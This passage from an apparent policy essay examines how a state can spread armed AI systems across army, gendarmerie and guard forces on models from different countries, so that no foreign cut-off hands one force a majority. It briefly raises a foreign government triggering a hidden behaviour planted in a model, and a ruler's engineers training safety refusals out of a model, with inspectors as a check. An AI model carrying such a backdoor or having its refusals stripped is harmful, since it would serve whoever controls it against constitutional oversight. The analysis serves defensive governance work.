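| Common authority | Pass abroad, because no foreign government directs two of the developers. Fail at home, because the president commands all three forces |

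These vendors are about as independent as imported vendors can be. But in a crisis the US government could shut off the army's model within hours, and the French government could do the same to the gendarmerie's. The Chinese government could not shut off the guard's copy, but it might be able to trigger a hidden behaviour planted before release.

The next table shows each force's share of the systems still working after a cut-off.

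| Who acts | Army (per cent) | Gendarmerie (per cent) | Guard (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Washington | 0 | 55 | 45 |
| Paris | 64 | 0 | 36 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Any two forces together outnumber the third until a cut-off, which leaves a single force with a majority. If the army is attempting a coup, an American cut-off would help to stop it. But if the president is using his guard to close parliament, and the American and French governments both suspend service to avoid taking sides, they would let him take control of the country.

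The state has given its most secure model to the guard, the force closest to the ruler. The state should also run the American and French models on its own hardware. If the American developer won't provide its weights, the army needs a self-hosted backup built on a different base model from the guard's.

### Whether outsiders make better checks

A president can threaten the head of a national champion with prosecution or the loss of state contracts. He has much less power over a foreign developer, to which a small country's business may matter little. If that developer trains its models to refuse to attack a parliament, the president can't easily force it to change the models.

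The same distance gives outsiders influence over who governs. Akimitsu cites the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can turn a smaller partner's dependence on trade into political power. A supplier's government could threaten to cut off supply to win a trade dispute or weaken an elected government it disliked.

Past behaviour gives little reason to expect foreign governments to side consistently with the constitution. French troops restored Gabon's president after a coup in 1964, and in 1979 they removed the ruler of the Central African Republic and installed his predecessor. American law bars most aid to governments that take power through a military coup against an elected leader. But after Egypt's army removed its elected president in 2013, the Obama administration avoided deciding whether that had been a coup.

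A contract could bar a foreign developer from suspending service unless the customer country's highest court agrees. That would restrain the developer but not its home government, whose orders it has to obey.

Self-hosting is a better compromise. It keeps the refusals that a foreign developer trained into the model and prevents anyone abroad from switching it off. But the ruler's engineers might train the refusals away, so the court or parliament should have inspectors who can check that each force is still running the approved version.

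France and South Korea are the best placed of the countries discussed here, since each has its own developer and the skills to host other developers' models. Even so, there is perhaps a one in ten chance that by 2030 either will have armed systems running on three separate base models, with each model running less than half of the systems and no foreign government able to switch off more than one of the models.

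Smaller states could probably manage two self-hosted open models from different countries, one fewer than the working threshold of three. They can partly compensate by automating less. Soldiers can still refuse an order, so a state that can't find a third vendor could keep people in charge of the units around its capital and use its machines at the border.
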